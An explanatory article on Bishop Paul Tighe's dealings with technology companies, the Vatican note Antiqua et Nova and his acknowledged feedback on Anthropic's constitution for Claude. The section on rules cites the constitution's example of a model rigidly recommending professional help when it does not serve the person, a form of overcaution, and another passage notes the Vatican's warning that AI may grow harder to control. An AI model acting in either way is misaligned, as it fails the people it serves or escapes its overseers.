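In 2016 a group of executives, including the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, approached Éric Salobir at a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area and asked how to contact the Vatican. Salobir, a French Dominican, had sat on the Vatican media committee with Tighe. According to The Irish Times, the executives wanted to involve faith traditions in general, but the Catholic Church had a headquarters they could approach. Tighe recalled that they "wanted to alert us to something that was coming".

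The Minerva Dialogues take their name from the church of Santa Maria sopra Minerva in Rome, beside the Dominican library where the first meeting took place. They have continued every year behind closed doors. Participants have included Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, as well as Vatican officials, theologians and philosophers. Tighe was at the first meeting and became a co-ordinator between the two sides, mostly, he says, because English is his first language. He already knew the names of some of the companies from home, since his father had worked for IDA Ireland, the state agency that seeks foreign investment.

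In December 2021, Tighe described the early sessions to Brian Green, director of technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics in California. *The Vatican and Artificial Intelligence* (Green, 2022) records that the executives chose articles that people without technical training could follow, and the group discussed them. The Vatican side found useful ideas in Thomas Aquinas but had to put them into terms the executives could understand. Tighe thought many of the best conversations happened away from the table, where people tried out ideas they might not have raised in the sessions.

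At one session the visitors showed how AI could improve diagnosis and tailor treatment to each patient. Tighe told The Irish Times he had thought this would be great for some people, but would widen the gap between them and everyone else unless healthcare became fairer.

Around 2018, Pope Francis called Tighe in and told him to develop his contacts, after business leaders had urged the Church to think more deliberately about AI. In September 2019, Tighe's council and the Vatican's department for human development held a public conference, "The Common Good in the Digital Age", with Hoffman and Mitchell Baker of Mozilla among the speakers. Tighe saw their attendance as a result of the private talks.

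Tighe told Green that the Vatican "is not the most coordinated administrative unit," and other parts of it had their own contacts with the industry. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences held conferences on AI, and in 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life joined IBM and Microsoft in launching the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of commitments.

### Santa Clara and the scholars

Green first met Tighe in April 2019 at Santa Clara, where Georgetown University had organised a seminar on AI for Chinese and Western scholars. They then brought together academics from Catholic universities and Catholics with senior jobs in technology. Tighe also got to know Brendan McGuire, an Irish priest and former technology executive whose parish in Los Altos includes employees of Silicon Valley companies.

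McGuire co-founded the Institute for Technology, Ethics and Culture, which the National Catholic Reporter article *Brendan McGuire* describes as a partnership between Santa Clara University and Tighe's dicastery. The institute produced a handbook on technology ethics. Catholic Review reports that it also supported *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, a book on AI ethics and anthropology by the North American AI Research Group. The group's scholars wrote the book, though AI and Faith, which interviewed Tighe about it, presents it as the Vatican's own.

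Tighe's role was to find people and get them talking. He told Green that he wanted his council to be "a kind of hub" for experts in Catholic universities, who met online for about two years because of the pandemic. When Green asked whether the conversations had led to anything, Tighe replied, "I am not sure anything has turned into direct actions." He did not think the Church was an actor in the field yet.

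### The Vatican's note on AI

On 28 January 2025 Tighe's dicastery and the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, which oversees Catholic teaching, issued *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a joint note on AI and human intelligence. National Catholic Reporter (2026) calls Tighe its co-author. The note's heading names only the two departments, and even a signature would show only who took responsibility for the text, because senior officials sign such notes on behalf of their departments. Given his experience, Tighe probably worked on it, but no one has shown that he co-wrote it.

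The dicasteries argue that "intelligence" means different things when applied to AI and to people. AI researchers call a system intelligent if it produces the right responses, however it does so. The dicasteries see human intelligence as belonging to the whole person. Following Aquinas, they distinguish intellect, which grasps a truth directly, from reason, which works towards one step by step. Both depend on having a body, living among other people and wanting the truth. A machine that works only with data cannot learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset, as a person can. The dicasteries conclude that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, and that it is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it.

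The argument depends heavily on its definition of thinking. If thinking requires a body and a life, then no program thinks, however well it performs, and no test could show otherwise. Advances in AI therefore can't refute the argument, but it also can't be used to predict what AI will be able to do. The Vatican note is also not quite consistent, because the dicasteries write that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which suggests that it might do so later.

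Their practical reason for distinguishing human from artificial intelligence is stronger. Whether or not machines think, people who treat the two as the same sort of thing may start to value each other by the work they can do, which would be bad for anyone who can do little, such as an unconscious patient.

The dicasteries hold that only human beings are moral agents, so the people who design, manage and use AI must answer for what it does. They admit that this is difficult when nobody can easily trace how a neural network reached its answer, and they want accountability at every stage. They worry mostly about social risks: a few powerful companies controlling the technology, wider inequality and the manipulation of public opinion. They also warn that AI systems may become harder to control as they learn more independently.

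Tighe told Vatican News that the note was not the final word. In the interview, which the Catholic bishops of England and Wales republished in *Bishop Tighe*, he described a broader intelligence, "our human capacity to find purpose and meaning in life", that machines can't really replace.

### His part in Claude's constitution

On 21 January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude, setting out the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. The acknowledgements in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) list Tighe, McGuire and Green among sixteen outsiders who gave "detailed feedback or discussion". Willison noticed the two clergymen the same day in *Claude's new constitution* (2026), though he counted fifteen names.

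Press accounts of Tighe's role differ. Observer's *The Catholic Priest Who Helped Write Anthropic's A.I. Ethics Code* (2026) gives McGuire the main credit and lists Tighe as a reviewer, while National Catholic Reporter says all three men contributed to the drafting. The acknowledgements don't support that, since they credit no outsider with writing. They credit Amanda Askell with most of the text and Joe Carlsmith with significant parts of many sections. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drafted much of the material on Claude's nature and helped gather outside comments. Some first-draft text came from Claude models. The acknowledgements don't distinguish people who gave feedback from those who only discussed the document.

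Tighe's own account suggests conversation more than editing. He told Taboada Castillo (2026), in *Is AI Claude christian?*, that Olah had been eager to talk to someone from the Catholic world and wanted feedback, "so we met with him informally".

He gave no date for the first meeting, and the other accounts don't establish one. OSV News reports that Olah contacted McGuire, and that Anthropic staff asked for the Vatican's help in bringing the industry together. In March 2026, Observer dated McGuire's help to "earlier this year", which would leave only three weeks before publication. McGuire told Crux that small talks with several companies went back seven to nine years, but Anthropic was founded in 2021. He also recalled a two-day session at which he, Tighe and Green spent one day with Anthropic and the other with companies including OpenAI and Google.

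A draft of the constitution existed by autumn 2025, so Tighe most likely commented on it between then and January 2026, and he may have met Olah earlier. Anthropic's meeting with about fifteen Christian thinkers in March 2026 was too late to explain the acknowledgement.

### Why he thinks rules are not enough

Tighe said that Anthropic's staff had decided "on their own" that imposing rules on Claude was not enough. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* supports his account. The previous constitution was a list of separate principles, and the company came to believe that a model needs to understand the reasons for its principles to handle situations that no rule covers.

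Askell and colleagues give the example of a rule telling Claude to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic. If Claude learned to follow the rule even when it didn't help the person, it might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. They still keep a few absolute prohibitions, and accept that clear rules make a model more predictable and harder to manipulate.

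So Tighe was agreeing with a decision the company had already made, though he had held a similar view for years. He told Green in 2021 that the Church should never present a norm without showing the vision behind it. But he cannot think rules are dispensable, since as a moral theologian he had defended the Church's ban on direct abortion even after rape.

He also told Taboada Castillo that Anthropic had taken "a very utilitarian approach to ethics", inspired by effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. He combined this complaint with the one about rules, but they are separate. A utilitarian judges an action by how much good it does overall, so a strict one would break any rule when doing so did more good.

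He stated his objection more clearly in 2021, when he said that scientists often end up judging actions by their consequences because doing so seems scientific, and then "what cannot be measured gets excluded". This fairly describes a common mistake, but a utilitarian could reply that friendship and trust are goods too, and that leaving them out misapplies utilitarianism.

### Other moral voices

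Tighe thinks good intentions do not guarantee a good result, because developers may have too narrow an idea of what is good for people. In 2026 he said developers "have to be open to listening to different voices and different perspectives". In 2021 he had also asked how the Church and other institutions could listen to people they tend to see as "passive recipients of our largess".

People ask chatbots about abortion and end-of-life care, and a developer who consults a bishop and a secular doctor on these subjects may get opposite advice. Tighe, drawing on Francis's encyclical *Fratelli tutti*, answered Green that people should search for the truth through dialogue and consensus, but that consensus does not create the truth. This fits his earlier opposition to relativism, but the developer still has to decide what the chatbot should say in the meantime. Tighe expected that people around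 the world might agree only on what AI should not be used for, much as they have agreed on certain prohibitions in the human rights tradition.

Not all Catholic thinkers like what Anthropic has done. In *Can AI be a tool for virtue?*, Mares (2026) reports that an audience of Thomists, followers of Aquinas, laughed in Rome on 6 March 2026 when Jean Gové, who co-ordinates the European AI Research Group in Tighe's dicastery, read aloud passages on ethics from Anthropic's constitution.

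Anthropic wants Claude to be virtuous, but for a Thomist virtue belongs to a person with a will and a conscience. A year before the constitution appeared, Tighe's dicastery had warned against language that blurs the line between human and machine. Askell and colleagues use words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" on purpose, because they expect Claude to reason with the human concepts in its training text. Tighe may have raised this concern with Olah, but searches found no record of his comments on the draft.

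### Regulation, catastrophe and consciousness

In his fullest remarks on regulation, made in 2021, Tighe was concerned that businesses were deciding the future of AI much more than governments or universities were, at a time when international organisations had lost authority. He liked the European Union's plan to regulate riskier uses of AI more strictly, which he called a "rather simple insight" that helps to set standards.

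In a talk to theologians at Trinity College Dublin on 23 August 2025, Tighe discussed work and the environment. The Dialog reports his concern that people now have tasks they compete with others to do, rather than jobs. According to Catholic Review (2025), he wanted more attention to AI's environmental cost and warned against "techno optimism", because dealing with climate change requires people to consume less.

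Searches found no statement by Tighe on whether AI could escape human control or cause human extinction. The closest is his comment to Green about Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Never Let Me Go*, in which a society that wanted to cure diseases ends up cloning people for their organs. Tighe took from it a fear of "creeping, well-intentioned incrementalism", in which nobody chooses the terrible result. This differs from the fear at Anthropic, which calls AI potentially one of the most dangerous technologies in history and gives human oversight of its models the highest priority.

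Tighe has said a little about machine consciousness. When Green jokingly asked whether he would baptise an AI that requested it, Tighe said he would not be inclined to. He cited the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who thought an AI could behave like a human but was very reluctant to call it conscious. Tighe thought an AI might come to belong in a household somewhat as a pet does. The comparison is a little awkward because a dog feels things, but he was talking about people's attachment to the machine and insisted that what it actually is remains a separate question.

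Anthropic has since written that it is uncertain whether Claude has any kind of consciousness. Searches found no later comment from Tighe on the subject.

### The encyclical and the new commission

Leo XIV presented his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 25 May 2026. According to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, it is about 40,000 words long, and in it Leo says he wants AI "disarmed", meaning freed from the assumption that technical power brings a right to govern. He also warns of mass unemployment and of weapons that make it easier to go to war.

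No source found for this report credits Tighe with drafting the encyclical. In 2021, he told Green that the Vatican might start planning some statement on AI, but added that he was "not talking encyclicals or anything". After Leo's encyclical appeared, he told The Irish Times that the Church could say what humanity should aspire to, but "we can't on our own bring that about". He hoped the encyclical would encourage people already working towards that.

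In May 2026, the Vatican also set up an AI commission that spans several dicasteries. Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Czerny warns of 'new forms of slavery' in AI age* identifies its president as Cardinal Michael Czerny, who headed the human development department when the commission began. Tighe had wanted better co-ordination since at least 2021, though he had hoped the Secretariat of State would provide it.

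### Moral cover, or no effect at all

Olah spoke at the launch of the encyclical, and Anthropic was the only AI company on the panel. Crux reports that critics saw this as close to giving the company an award. An unnamed Vatican official replied that "you can't dialogue with everyone". This is a poor defence, because the Vatican had been talking to many companies for ten years.

McGuire said that Anthropic employed about 60 of the roughly 100 engineers in the world who work on interpretability, the study of how AI models reach their outputs. He also compared refusing to talk to technology companies with the attitude in Northern Ireland that anyone who spoke to the enemy was the enemy.

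The wider charge is "ethics washing", or using the moral seriousness of religion to improve a company's reputation. Green told Scientific American that Anthropic was sincere as far as he could tell, and that religious thinkers would soon notice if it were not. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, doubted that sincerity was the right test. She thought it might make more sense to ask whether companies act ethically, and to note what their business model pushes them towards.

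Véliz's point is a particular problem for Tighe, because he relies so much on sincerity. He told Taboada Castillo that Olah's "absolute sincerity" had struck him, and that the Church should offer people like Olah "moral backing for their desire to do good". But Olah said at the launch that every leading AI lab, including his own, faces incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, and he asked for outside critics.

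A company benefits from backing whether or not it then behaves well. Criticism is harder to misuse, and Tighe said in 2021 that growing trust had allowed both sides to criticise each other more frankly. The meetings are private, so the public cannot check this.

The opposite worry is that the talks hardly matter to the industry. Tighe passed on a similar warning from Koch, who said that one day AI would already have happened while people were still discussing it. Green told Scientific American that everyone at his March 2026 meeting with Anthropic was keen to listen, but that it was unclear how anyone would use what they heard.

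McGuire insisted to Crux that companies do heed the Vatican, citing people of goodwill he had met at several of them. This shows that some of their staff will listen. Askell and colleagues wrote that the outside comments had improved the constitution "immensely", but did not identify any passage that Tighe or another commenter had changed.
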